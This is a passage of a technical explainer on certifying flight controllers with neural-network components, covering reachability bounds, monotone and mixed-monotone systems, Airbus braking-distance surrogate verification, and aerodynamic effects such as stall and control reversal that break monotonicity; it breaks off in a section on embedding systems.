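# Certifying flight controllers with learned components: reachability analysis, robust invariant sets and the limits of monotonicity

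## Flight control, learned components and what a proof has to cover

A flight controller is the part of an aircraft that reads the sensors and moves the control surfaces and throttle many times a second. Today it is mostly software. Engineers usually write its rules by hand, starting from equations for how the aircraft moves. Since the 1990s researchers have also built flight controllers that contain neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program fits the weights to recorded data or simulated flights. A part whose behaviour comes from such fitting is a learned component.

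Certification is the process by which an aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether a design is safe enough for civil flight. The designer of a hand-written controller can name the requirement that each rule serves. Nobody can do that for a neural network's weights, because a single weight means almost nothing on its own. An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), lists autonomous flight control and collision avoidance among the uses with great potential, but describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. One proposed approach is to prove mathematically that the aircraft and the network together stay within safe limits in every situation the proof's assumptions allow.

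### The aircraft as a controlled system

The state of an aircraft is the list of numbers that settles how it will move next, given whatever acts on it from now on. Speed, height, the direction of the nose and the rate at which the nose is turning all belong to it. The plant is the thing under control: the aircraft, the actuators that move its surfaces, and the air around it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the relation between plant and controller in two lines:

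x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)
u_k = π(x_k, r_k)

Here x_k is the state at time step k, u_k is the command, w_k is a disturbance such as a gust, and r_k is the target set by the pilot or the flight plan. The function f is the plant and π is the controller. Substituting the second line into the first gives the closed loop, in which the state determines the command and the command changes the state. A controller that overreacts to a high nose pushes the nose too low, then overreacts to that. Whether this oscillation dies out depends on the plant as much as on the controller, so it can't be determined by inspecting the controller alone.

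The angle of attack is the most important state variable in what follows. The FAA's fact sheet *Angle of Attack Awareness* defines it as the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord, the straight line from its leading edge to its trailing edge. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops, drag rises, and the aircraft is stalled. SKYbrary's *Stall* (2025) gives a typical critical angle of around 15 degrees.

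A wing can stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting, so the FAA fact sheet describes the pilots' term "stalling speed" as misleading. In a steep turn, the wing has to support more than the aircraft's weight, so it operates closer to the critical angle and reaches it at a higher airspeed than in level flight.

The flight envelope is the set of states in which an aircraft can fly safely. Some of its boundaries are simple limits on one variable. For example, the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* classifies unintentionally exceeding 25 degrees nose up, 10 degrees nose down or 45 degrees of bank as an upset. It also includes flight within those limits at an airspeed inappropriate for the conditions, which can involve a stall. No single airspeed marks this boundary, so a safety proof has to handle combinations of state variables.

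### Where a learned component can sit

A learned component is most exposed in the inner control loop, where the network's output goes straight to the control surfaces. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, flew a small interceptor drone this way. Their network takes in 114 numbers, covering the target's estimated position and the drone's own motion at three moments half a second apart. It outputs a throttle setting and three surface commands 50 times a second, bypassing the ordinary autopilot completely. The drone intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flight.

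The network learned by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Stalling was one of the main difficulties, so Van Hamersveld and colleagues added a penalty that starts at a warning angle of attack and reaches its maximum at the angle limit. They weighted it so that the penalty for approaching a stall exceeds the reward for closing on the target. This is a sensible way to make stalls rare, but the penalty acts only during training, and nothing in the finished network enforces the angle limit. In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics as having no closed-loop guarantee of its own.

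A more cautious design keeps a conventional controller and lets the network add a correction. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a fairly small network, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, supplies a limited correction for a simulated F-18. Conventional feedback counteracts the network's errors, and a filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. In trials of recovery from upsets, the combination gave the best overall trade-off. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) argues for shrinking the learned part further, because engineers who already have a model of the aircraft can design a stabilising controller directly, and learning one from scratch adds an unnecessary problem.

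Guidance, the choice of where to fly, is a step further out. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reports that AI agents flew a US Air Force test jet through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) describes flights in which an agent controls a modified F-16 under human supervision. Civil manufacturers have more modest uses in mind. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer name flight-path prediction and perception in poor visibility as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A perception network does not command the aircraft, but its errors still enter the control loop as wrong measurements.

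A learned component can also advise manoeuvres, such as "climb" or "descend", when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* cites ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard whose designers replaced hand-built scenarios with weighted risk models from machine learning.

Advice of this kind can be stored in an enormous lookup table, with a score for every manoeuvre in every situation. A network trained to reproduce the scores takes far less memory. The networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, are the usual example and a standard test in verification research. Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) opens its examples with them. Unlike other learned components, a compressed table has a reference answer at every table entry, and a computer can check them all, but those checks don't cover the inputs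 between entries.

In all these places, the safety case depends on when the learning stops. The FAA roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can assess a fixed network once, and again for each new version. Nobody can assess every version of a network that changes in flight, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic.

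*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known flight experience with both kinds, a NASA–Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B. The first flights used pre-trained networks to estimate how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls and to changes in its motion. By 2003 the networks updated those estimates in flight, though the flight controls did not make full use of them. From 2006 a network that learned in flight added its output to the command. It improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. Results were mixed in tests of control-surface faults, with a slight gain in pitch response in some cases and occasional rolling oscillations in others, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Verification of adaptive controllers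 was one of the main aims of NASA's next project.

A proof can treat a frozen network as one fixed function π. If the weights change in flight, they become part of the state, and the proof has to account for thousands of extra variables. Below, "learned component" means a frozen one unless online learning is explicitly mentioned.

### What tests leave out

A flight test or a simulation run follows one start and one history of gusts. Testers can do millions of runs, and they still have only a sample. How much can hide between the samples? Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2:

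y = 1000 · [ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.001) + ReLU(x − 1.002)]

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This network's output is zero almost everywhere, but it climbs to 1 at x = 1.001 and is back at zero by x = 1.002. Tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 2 all return zero, 201 in total. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Finer grids also quickly become impractical, since a hundred values for each of six state variables already means a trillion runs. Most networks probably contain nothing so sharp, but testing alone cannot establish that a particular network doesn't.

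A set-based proof starts from a region of states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this requirement as X̂_{t+1} ⊇ g(X_t), where g is one step of the closed loop, X_t is the set of possible states now, X̂_{t+1} is the computed set for the next step, and ⊇ means "contains". A method that always satisfies this is sound, meaning it never leaves out a possible outcome. The computed set may also include states the system can't reach, in which case it is an over-approximation. Computing the exact set is infeasible for most nonlinear aircraft models with networks in them, so over-approximation is the normal case.

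If the over-approximation avoids every unsafe state, so does the real set inside it, and the proof is complete. If it includes an unsafe state, the aircraft may be able to reach that state, or the computation may have been loose. Li and colleagues' verifier therefore returns one of three results: verified, falsified (it found a concrete counterexample) or unknown.

Soundness also holds only relative to the model. Engineers choose the starting region, the largest gust and the equations of the plant, so the proof does not cover a gust stronger than the one they assumed.

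### Bounding a network's output

The simplest sound method pushes intervals through the network one layer at a time. Multiplying [a, b] by a positive weight c gives [ca, cb], and a negative weight swaps the ends. To add two intervals, add their lower ends and their upper ends. ReLU raises any negative end to zero. Now take

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x in [0, 2].

The inputs to the two units lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so their outputs after ReLU lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, so the method returns [−1, 2].

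The true range is [0, 1]. When x is below 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second. The interval method includes −1 because it does not track that both units read the same x.

Specialists call this the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example in which x lies in [0, 1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although it is always zero. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that the bounds also get looser with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's inflated intervals. For the spike network above, the method returns [−1998, 1998]. This interval contains the spike, which the 201 tests missed, but it is useless as a bound on an output between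 0 and 1.

The remedy is to remember where the numbers came from. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) carries formulas in the inputs through the network in place of bare numbers, and proves that the resulting bounds contain the true range and never exceed the plain interval ones. Li and colleagues trap each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x) is exactly x, because x is never negative. ReLU(x − 1) lies below the line x/2 and above the line x − 1 on the whole interval. Subtracting gives

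x − x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − (x − 1), which is x/2 ≤ y ≤ 1.

Since x/2 is at least 0, the bound is [0, 1], which is the true range. The x cancels on the right because the method kept it as a variable. For larger networks, the bound rarely matches the true range. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0 here would have given an upper bound of 2.

When the bounding lines are too loose, the verifier can split the input region into pieces and bound each one separately. This also tightens plain interval bounds. In the example, cutting [0, 2] in half improves the combined bound from [−1, 2] to [0, 2], and using eight equal pieces improves it to [0, 1.25]. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The number of pieces can still grow very quickly as state variables are added, and deciding properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete,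 so no known method is fast on every network.

These methods bound the network in isolation. In flight, the network's output moves the aircraft, which changes the network's next input, so any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early attempts to combine network bounds with a model of the dynamics often had large over-approximation errors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to methods that analyse the network and the dynamics separately and must then reconcile two different descriptions.

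### A toy model of pitch

The following toy model illustrates closed-loop questions. It has round coefficients to keep the arithmetic easy, and it leaves out stall, changes of speed and actuator delay.

α′ = −α + q
q′ = −4α − 2q + w

Here α is the error in angle of attack, measured as the number of degrees the angle lies above or below the controller's target. The pitch rate q is how fast the nose is rising, in degrees per second. A prime means the rate of change per second. The disturbance w, in degrees per second squared, represents gusts and modelling errors, and its size never exceeds a stated limit.

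Each term has a physical reading:

- **+q in the first line:** a rising nose increases the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
- **−α in the first line:** a larger angle gives more lift, which bends the flight path upward after the nose and takes some of the angle away again.
- **−4α in the second line:** when the angle is too large, the tail and the controller push the nose down.
- **−2q in the second line:** this is damping, which resists whatever rotation is going on.

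The model already includes the controller's feedback. Its second line could, for example, be the sum of −α − 0.5q from the airframe and −3α − 1.5q from the controller, but many other pairs give the same sum.

When w is zero, the eigenvalues determine the behaviour. They are the solutions of λ² + 3λ + 6 = 0, which are −1.5 ± 1.94i. Because the real part is −1.5, the motion shrinks by half about every 0.46 seconds. The imaginary part makes it oscillate as it shrinks, with a period of about 3.2 seconds. If the angle starts 2 degrees too high and the nose is not rotating, the error passes through zero after about 0.9 seconds, reaches −0.2 degrees at 1.4 seconds, and then returns toward zero. That overshoot will matter for monotonicity, the question of whether more of one thing always leads to more of another.

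A steady disturbance w shifts the resting point. When both rates of change are zero, α = q = w/6, so a constant disturbance of 6 degrees per second squared holds the angle 1 degree from its undisturbed value.

If a learned correction adds its output y to the second line, the crudest way to cover it is to count y as part of the disturbance. For the small network above, the straight-line bound gives an added disturbance between 0 and 1. Plain intervals give one between −1 and 2, which is three times as wide. Both analyses are conservative because they assume the correction can take its worst value at every instant, even though the network's inputs determine that value.

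## What monotonicity means, what it saves and where flight breaks it

A function is monotone in an input if, with everything else fixed, its output never falls as that input rises, or never rises. Either way, the extreme outputs occur at the ends of the input's range, so checking both ends covers everything in between. Engineers routinely use this shortcut, often without stating it, as when they test the strongest gust and assume that weaker ones are safe.

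In flight control, monotonicity can describe the network, the aircraft's response to a command, or the way the whole state changes over time. Each property allows its own shortcut, and proving one often does not help prove another.

### Three properties with one name

A learned component is a monotone network if its output never falls when a chosen input rises. For example, a network that estimates braking distance should never return a shorter distance just because the runway is wet. If the network is monotone in every input, evaluating it once with every input at its lowest value and once with every input at its highest gives its exact output range over a box of inputs, so interval and straight-line bounds are unnecessary.

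An aircraft's response is monotone if, from the same starting state, a larger command never produces a smaller effect at a given later time. If the only danger is too large an effect, the safe commands are all those below some threshold. An engineer can find that threshold once and put a limiter on the command.

Order-preserving dynamics are a property of whole trajectories. Write x ≤ y for two states if every component of x is at most the matching component of y. The dynamics preserve order if a trajectory that starts below another one, with inputs that are never larger, stays below it from then on. Researchers call such a system a monotone system. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, define it for a single time step:

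x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v)

Here u and v are inputs, which may be commands or disturbances. For a smooth f on a box of states and inputs, this condition holds exactly when every partial derivative of f is nonnegative.

In continuous time, with x′ = f(x, w), the test is a little weaker. The cross-terms, ∂f_i/∂x_j with i ≠ j, and the derivatives with respect to w must be nonnegative, but a component's effect on its own rate of change can have any sign. Suppose the lower trajectory is about to overtake the upper one in component i. At that moment the two have the same value of component i, so its effect on itself is the same for both. The upper trajectory's other components are at least as large, so with nonnegative cross-terms, the rate of change of its component i is also at least as large, and it never gets overtaken. A discrete step can take one trajectory past the other without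 the two ever being equal. The rule x_{k+1} = −0.5x_k has no cross-terms, but it sends 2 to −1 and leaves 0 at 0, which reverses their order.

Order preservation is more useful than the other two properties. One simulation starts at the lowest corner of a box of states, with the disturbance always at its minimum. Another starts at the highest corner, with the disturbance always at its maximum. Every other trajectory from the box stays between these two, so they replace the trillion runs of the earlier six-variable grid.

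*Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) distinguishes systems that preserve order between states under the same input from systems that also preserve it when the inputs differ. Only the second, stronger property implies a monotone response, because it covers two identical aircraft that receive different commands.

Linear systems allow a similar shortcut because of convexity. With the disturbance history fixed, the state at time t is a weighted sum of the starting values plus a constant, so a start halfway between two corners ends halfway between their end points. The trajectories from all the corners therefore enclose the rest, whether or not the dynamics preserve order. But the number of trajectories to compute doubles with each variable, from 4 for two variables to 64 for six.

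For nonlinear systems in general, checking every corner of the box is not enough, because the extreme value can lie inside it. For example, the spike network described earlier outputs 0 at both ends of its range and reaches 1 in between.

### The braking-distance studies

The fullest aviation example of a monotone-network requirement comes from Airbus. Authorities accept the company's physics models of braking distance, but the models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A surrogate, which is a small network trained to reproduce such a model, can run there. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, points out that overestimating the distance makes a crew overcautious, while underestimating it can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

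This work uses monotonicity in the physics and, in one experiment, in the network. Braking distance grows with speed, so the reference model's value at the top of a speed interval is an upper limit for every lower speed in it. A finite number of reference runs can therefore cover a continuous range. In the experiment, the team trained a monotone network on these upper limits, which guaranteed that it never underestimated the distance, but its root-mean-square error was 445.7, against 3.3 for a network trained in the ordinary way. Ducoffe also describes a method that applies straight-line bounds to the gap between the surrogate network and the reference model. This method requires the physics to be monotone, but not the network.

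The second use of monotonicity is to require that the network's estimated distance get longer when the brakes get worse. If the network violates this rule, a crew with a burst tyre could see a shorter distance than a crew with four good brakes at the same speed and weight. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, Vidot (2022) measured how often one such network breaks the rule.

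The network is small, with 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 ReLU units. Ten of the inputs describe the four brakes, each of which can be, from best to worst, normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released. One combination of brake states counts as worse than another if no brake is better and at least one is worse. Many pairs of combinations cannot be compared, such as one with a burst brake on the left and one with a burst brake on the right, and the rule does not apply to them.

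Vidot turned the check into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The linear layers fit directly. Each ReLU unit, with input h and output z, becomes

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ M·a, z ≤ h + M(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

where M is a constant larger than any value that can occur. Setting a = 1 forces z = h, and a = 0 forces z = 0, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. The program contains two copies of the network. Their inputs agree in everything except the brakes, which are worse in the second copy.

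The method divides the input space into cells. For each cell, a solver checks whether the network gives the worse brakes a shorter distance for any pair of inputs. If it doesn't, the rule holds throughout the cell. If it does, the solver then checks whether the network orders any pair correctly. If there is no such pair, the network breaks the rule everywhere in the cell. The remaining cells contain both kinds of pairs, and the next round divides them into smaller cells.

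Vidot calls the violating share of the space the "non-monotonic space coverage". Cells that violate the rule everywhere give a lower bound on it, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. Five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop:

| Round | Cells at this level of detail | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
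| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

These figures are shares of a grid, so they are a poor guide to how many landings would be affected. The share of landings could be lower than 1.5% if the violations fall on brake failures that almost never happen, or higher if they fall on common combinations. The figures also count a violation of one metre the same as one of 300. Vidot proposes measuring the total size of the violations as future work.

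Vidot argues that some violations can be tolerated because authorities certify whole systems. Forcing the network to be monotone everywhere may make it less accurate, and if the designers know exactly where it isn't monotone, another function can take over there. That seems reasonable for inputs like brake states, which the aircraft knows and which take few values. It would take some engineering, though, since 1.61% of the finest grid is about 1.7 million cells and the on-board monitor needs a compact description of them.

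Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, a journal article on the same method and case study, expect that future regulations may require formal verification of monotonicity. The European regulator EASA has already examined such a test in its ForMuLA project. Published measurements have since covered other properties. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, still lists monotonicity in some inputs as a requirement for surrogates, but reports results for local stability, which means that a small change in input keeps the output within a set band. For a network that predicts structural stress from loads, about 45% of 1,000 test points failed. A later tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, returns to the braking-distance networks and applies abstract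 interpretation, a family of sound over-approximation methods. Hypersafety properties, such as monotonicity, compare several runs of a program.

Designers can also build monotonicity into the network. If all weights are nonnegative and no activation function ever decreases, raising an input never lowers the output. With ReLU units, however, such a network cannot represent a response that rises and then levels off, because its slope can never decrease as the input grows. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network with nonnegative weights can approximate any monotone function if it alternates units that level off on the left with units that level off on the right.

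*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) leaves the weights unconstrained instead. Its training penalises slopes of the wrong sign at random points. A verifier then checks the whole domain, and if the network fails, training resumes with a larger penalty. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) visits these regions one at a time and checks the signs of the coefficients, which also shows where any violation is. In an industrial project on wildfire detection, *veriFIRE* (2026) uses standard verifiers and puts an extra layer in front of the network so that the only remaining input is the intensity of one fire against one background. The guarantee therefore covers only that pair of images.

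*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that, for the same network and input region, monotonicity is exactly as hard to verify in the worst case as robustness, the property that small input changes don't alter the result much. Vidot, however, describes monotonicity as harder to verify, and in practice it has to hold over the whole domain, whereas engineers usually check robustness in a small neighbourhood of one input. The problem is harder still for networks with smooth, S-shaped activations, so most checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or sometimes return "unknown".

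### Stall, height loss and control reversal

A monotone network does not make the aircraft's response monotone, because the response depends on the air and the airframe. Stall is the simplest example. The lift coefficient measures lift with the effects of speed, air density and wing size divided out. Take this toy curve for it, with α now meaning the full angle of attack in degrees:

C = 1.5 − 0.006(α − 15)²

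The lift coefficient is 0.9 at an angle of attack of α = 5 degrees, peaks at 1.5 at α = 15 and returns to 0.9 at α = 25. Checking only the two ends would give a coefficient of 0.9 for the whole range, although the wing can produce two-thirds more lift. Suppose a network takes the lift commanded by the autopilot and returns a target angle that rises steadily from 5 to 25 degrees as the command increases. The network is monotone, but the resulting lift rises until the angle reaches 15 degrees and then falls.

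The slope of the curve is 0.012(15 − α), so increasing α adds lift below 15 degrees and reduces it above. A controller that raises the nose when lift is too low therefore corrects its error below the peak. Above the peak, raising the nose increases the error, so the controller raises it further and the stall deepens.

Even an unstalled aircraft can respond the wrong way at first. Most aircraft control pitch with a surface on the tail. To raise the nose, that surface pushes the tail down. The wing produces extra lift only once the nose has risen, so for a moment the net effect is an extra downward force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nose-up command of size u changes the vertical acceleration by u(2t − 0.5) metres per second squared during the first second. The change in height is then u(t³/3 − t²/4). After half a second, a command of 1 has lowered the aircraft by about 2 centimetres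 and a command of 2 by about 4. After a full second, they have raised it by about 8 and 17 centimetres.

So a larger command means less height at half a second and more at one second, and the response is monotone at each moment but in opposite directions. A drop of a few centimetres rarely matters at altitude, but it might just above a runway, and a large aircraft that rotates slowly drops further.

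Control reversal depends on speed. A lowered aileron, the hinged surface near the wingtip, increases lift on its side and rolls the aircraft away from that side. It also twists the flexible wing nose-down, which removes some of that lift. In a simple model, the share of the rolling effect that remains is 1 − (V/V_R)², where V is the airspeed and V_R is the reversal speed. The share is 0.36 at 80% of V_R and −0.21 at 110%, where the aircraft rolls the wrong way. The response is monotone at any one speed, but its direction changes as the speed passes V_R. Designers normally keep V_R outside the flight envelope, so a proof confined to that envelope avoids the problem, provided the wing is as stiff as the model assumes.

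Something similar happens at low speed, in what pilots call the region of reversed command. Raising the nose makes the aircraft climb at first. Then the extra drag slows it, and if engine power stays the same, it ends up climbing less than before, or sinking.

### When the safe commands are in the middle, or at both ends

Safety can also be non-monotone even when the response is monotone. In the toy lift curve, suppose an aircraft needs a lift coefficient of at least 1.2 to pull up over a ridge, which the wing produces between 7.9 and 22.1 degrees. The controller must also keep the angle below 15 degrees to avoid a stall, so the safe targets run from 7.9 up to 15. At 5 degrees the aircraft hits the ridge, and at 25 it stalls. Someone who tried only the weakest and the strongest pull-up would wrongly conclude that nothing could save the aircraft. The same would be true of a curve that never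 peaks, as long as the angle still had an upper limit, because the ridge rules out small commands and the limit rules out large ones.

Collision avoidance can produce the opposite pattern, where both extreme commands are safe but some between them are not, even when height responds linearly to the command. For example, another aircraft is at the same height and 20 seconds away, and the two must pass at least 100 metres apart vertically. Each metre per second of vertical speed changes the height at that point by 20 metres. If the controller can choose any vertical speed from −8 to 8 metres per second, the safe choices are climbs or descents of 5 to 8, while level flight leads straight to the other aircraft.

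This mistake is more dangerous than the one in the ridge example, because checking the ends gives a false "safe" rather than a false "unsafe". It also affects the design of learned controllers. If a network's output is continuous, and it commands a climb in one situation and a descent in another, it must command level flight somewhere along any path between them. Averaging two safe commands has the same effect. The ACAS Xu networks avoid this problem by scoring separate advisories, from which the system picks one.

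### Static stability

An aircraft is statically stable if, when a disturbance raises its nose, the change in airflow pushes the nose back down. This property is desirable in most aircraft, but it rules out order preservation in the earlier pitch model. The cross-terms in that model are +1, for the effect of pitch rate on the angle-of-attack error α, and −4, for the effect of α on pitch rate. Measuring a variable in the opposite direction sometimes makes a negative cross-term positive without making another negative. Here, counting nose-down rotation as positive changes the cross-terms to −1 and +4, and reversing both variables changes neither sign. The product of the two cross-terms is −4 under every choice of signs, so one of them is always negative.

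More elaborate linear changes of coordinates also fail. If a linear system preserves any order of this general kind, at least one of its slowest-decaying motions doesn't oscillate, which requires a real eigenvalue. The pitch model's only eigenvalues are the complex pair −1.5 ± 1.94i.

Suppose someone uses the two-corner shortcut anyway, with both variables starting anywhere between −2 and 2 and no disturbance. The trajectories from the low corner (−2, −2) and the high corner (2, 2) both pass through α = 0 after about 1.15 seconds, so the shortcut puts the angle error at exactly zero for every start in the box. But the trajectory from (2, −2) is then at −0.29 degrees, and the one from (−2, 2) is at +0.29. This is much worse than a loose bound, which would still contain the real states. Because the model is linear, the trajectories from all four corners give the right range.

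Feedback creates the same obstacle even where the airframe doesn't. A simple model of roll is φ′ = p and p′ = −2p + 5u, where φ is the bank angle, p the roll rate and u the aileron command. The cross-terms are 1 and 0 and the command's coefficient is +5, so this plant preserves order and responds monotonically to the command. Suppose a sensible monotone network sets u from φ, commanding more roll to the left the further the aircraft banks to the right. The network has to oppose the bank to correct it, so wherever its output changes with φ, it adds a negative cross-term to the second equation. The closed loop then no longer preserves order, even though the plant and the network are both monotone.

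A designer could make the closed loop preserve order by choosing a different controller. In the pitch model, a controller that cancels the airframe's own restoring push does this by changing the −4 to 0. The closed loop still settles, but more slowly, with the slowest part of the motion halving every 0.69 seconds instead of every 0.46. A steady disturbance of 6 degrees per second squared also holds the angle 3 degrees from its target instead of 1. The change makes the analysis easier but the aircraft worse at rejecting gusts, which seems like a poor trade-off for most aircraft.

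### Where the assumption earns its keep

Outside flight, many systems preserve order without that sacrifice. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) gives traffic as the standard example, because more cars on one stretch of road do not lead to fewer cars further down. Population models, queues and some chemical reaction networks also preserve order.

Recent safety proofs for monotone systems need little computation. Most of them look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is low at every allowed start and high at every unsafe state, and that never crosses the level between the two as the system moves. Finding one usually means searching the whole state space, and the computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe set of a monotone system is upper-closed, meaning that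 every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, then the system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists. Because the certificate and the dynamics both preserve order, checking a finite number of cell boundaries is enough to verify the whole continuous space.

Their method needs only a simulator to query, not the system's equations, and under mild conditions the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables. They used it to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The competing methods they tried either failed to converge or ran out of memory. Nadali and colleagues had reached a similar scale the year before, with a power grid of about 13,000 variables.

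Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues need even less, only recorded trajectories. The basic idea is that if one run stayed below a limit, every run that starts lower stays below it too, so a single recording covers a whole region. Unknown disturbances complicate this, because the recorded run may have been lucky. The method therefore adds a margin, which after t steps is

L_w·D_w·(1 + L_x + … + L_x^{t−1})

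where L_x limits how much one step can stretch the gap between two states, and L_w·D_w limits what the disturbance can add in a step. Suppose the disturbance adds at most 0.1. With L_x = 0.9 the margin never exceeds 1, but with L_x = 1.1 it passes 100 within 50 steps. So the method suits systems that pull neighbouring trajectories together. For large networks of monotone parts, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) learns a separate certificate for each part and links them with a global condition.

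None of these benchmarks is an aircraft, and the main difficulty in flight is its negative feedback loops. The requirement of an upper-closed unsafe set is a less serious obstacle, even though an aircraft can be either too fast or too slow. A monotone system also preserves the reversed order, so an engineer verifying a finished controller could prove the upper and lower limits separately. When designing a controller, the same command has to respect both limits at once.

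Restricting the region can restore some of the missing monotonicity. Nadali and colleagues state the traffic property only "under normal flow conditions", and a similar restriction works for lift. In the toy lift curve, lift always increases with angle below 13 degrees.

Assuming that the angle stays below 13 degrees doesn't make the proof circular, even if that is what it is meant to show, as long as the bounds computed under the assumption also stay below 13 degrees for the whole manoeuvre. To leave the region, the real trajectory would have to reach 13 degrees at some first moment. The assumption holds up to that moment, so the bounds are valid and keep the angle below 13 degrees, which means the trajectory never leaves the region.

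No such restriction removes the −4 from the pitch model, because it is the same in every state. For that case, Alavi and colleagues point to embedding the system in a larger one that preserves order. The embedding separates the influences that increase each variable from those that decrease it.

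## Mixed monotonicity and interval bounds

Two corners are still enough to bound a function that rises in some places and falls in others, if the function can be split into a rising part and a falling part. Suppose f = g − h, where g and h never decrease. Then between a and b, f is at least g(a) − h(b) and at most g(b) − h(a). Functions that can be split this way are called mixed-monotone.

For example, the toy lift curve, C = 1.5 − 0.006(α − 15)², can be written as g − h. Here g equals the curve up to 15 degrees and stays at 1.5 beyond, while h is zero up to 15 degrees and 0.006(α − 15)² beyond. For angles between 5 and 25 degrees, the lower bound is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the upper bound is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The true range is 0.9 to 1.5, so the lower bound is loose, but the interval includes the peak, which evaluating the curve only at the two endpoints would miss.

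Every split gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. Splitting the small network from earlier, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), into its two terms gives [−1, 2] on [0, 2], the same as plain interval arithmetic. But this function never decreases, so g can be the whole function and h can be zero, which gives the true range, [0, 1].

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) learns the split during training. The network is the difference of two monotone networks and is trained directly for tight output bounds. Bounding the trained network requires only evaluations at two corners of the input box. These bounds cover only the network, not the closed loop.

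### One trajectory that bounds all the others

For a system x′ = f(x, w), the split applies to the rates of change. A decomposition function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) takes two copies of the state and the disturbance. The plain copy carries the influences that push a variable up, and the copy with hats carries those that push it down. Abate and Coogan, in *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*, require the following:

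- If the two copies are equal, d gives back the original rates: d(x, w, x, w) = f(x, w).
- The rate of component i never falls when w or any other component of x rises.
- The rate of component i never rises when ŵ or any component of x̂ rises.

As with monotone systems, a component's effect on its own rate can have either sign. In the pitch model, only the −4α term needs a hat, because it is the only negative cross-term:

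d_α = −α + q
d_q = −4α̂ − 2q + w

The embedding system uses d to move the two ends of an interval for each variable. It has twice as many variables as the original, here a low and a high end for the angle error and for the pitch rate:

α_L′ = −α_L + q_L
q_L′ = −4α_H − 2q_L + w_L
α_H′ = −α_H + q_H
q_H′ = −4α_L − 2q_H + w_H

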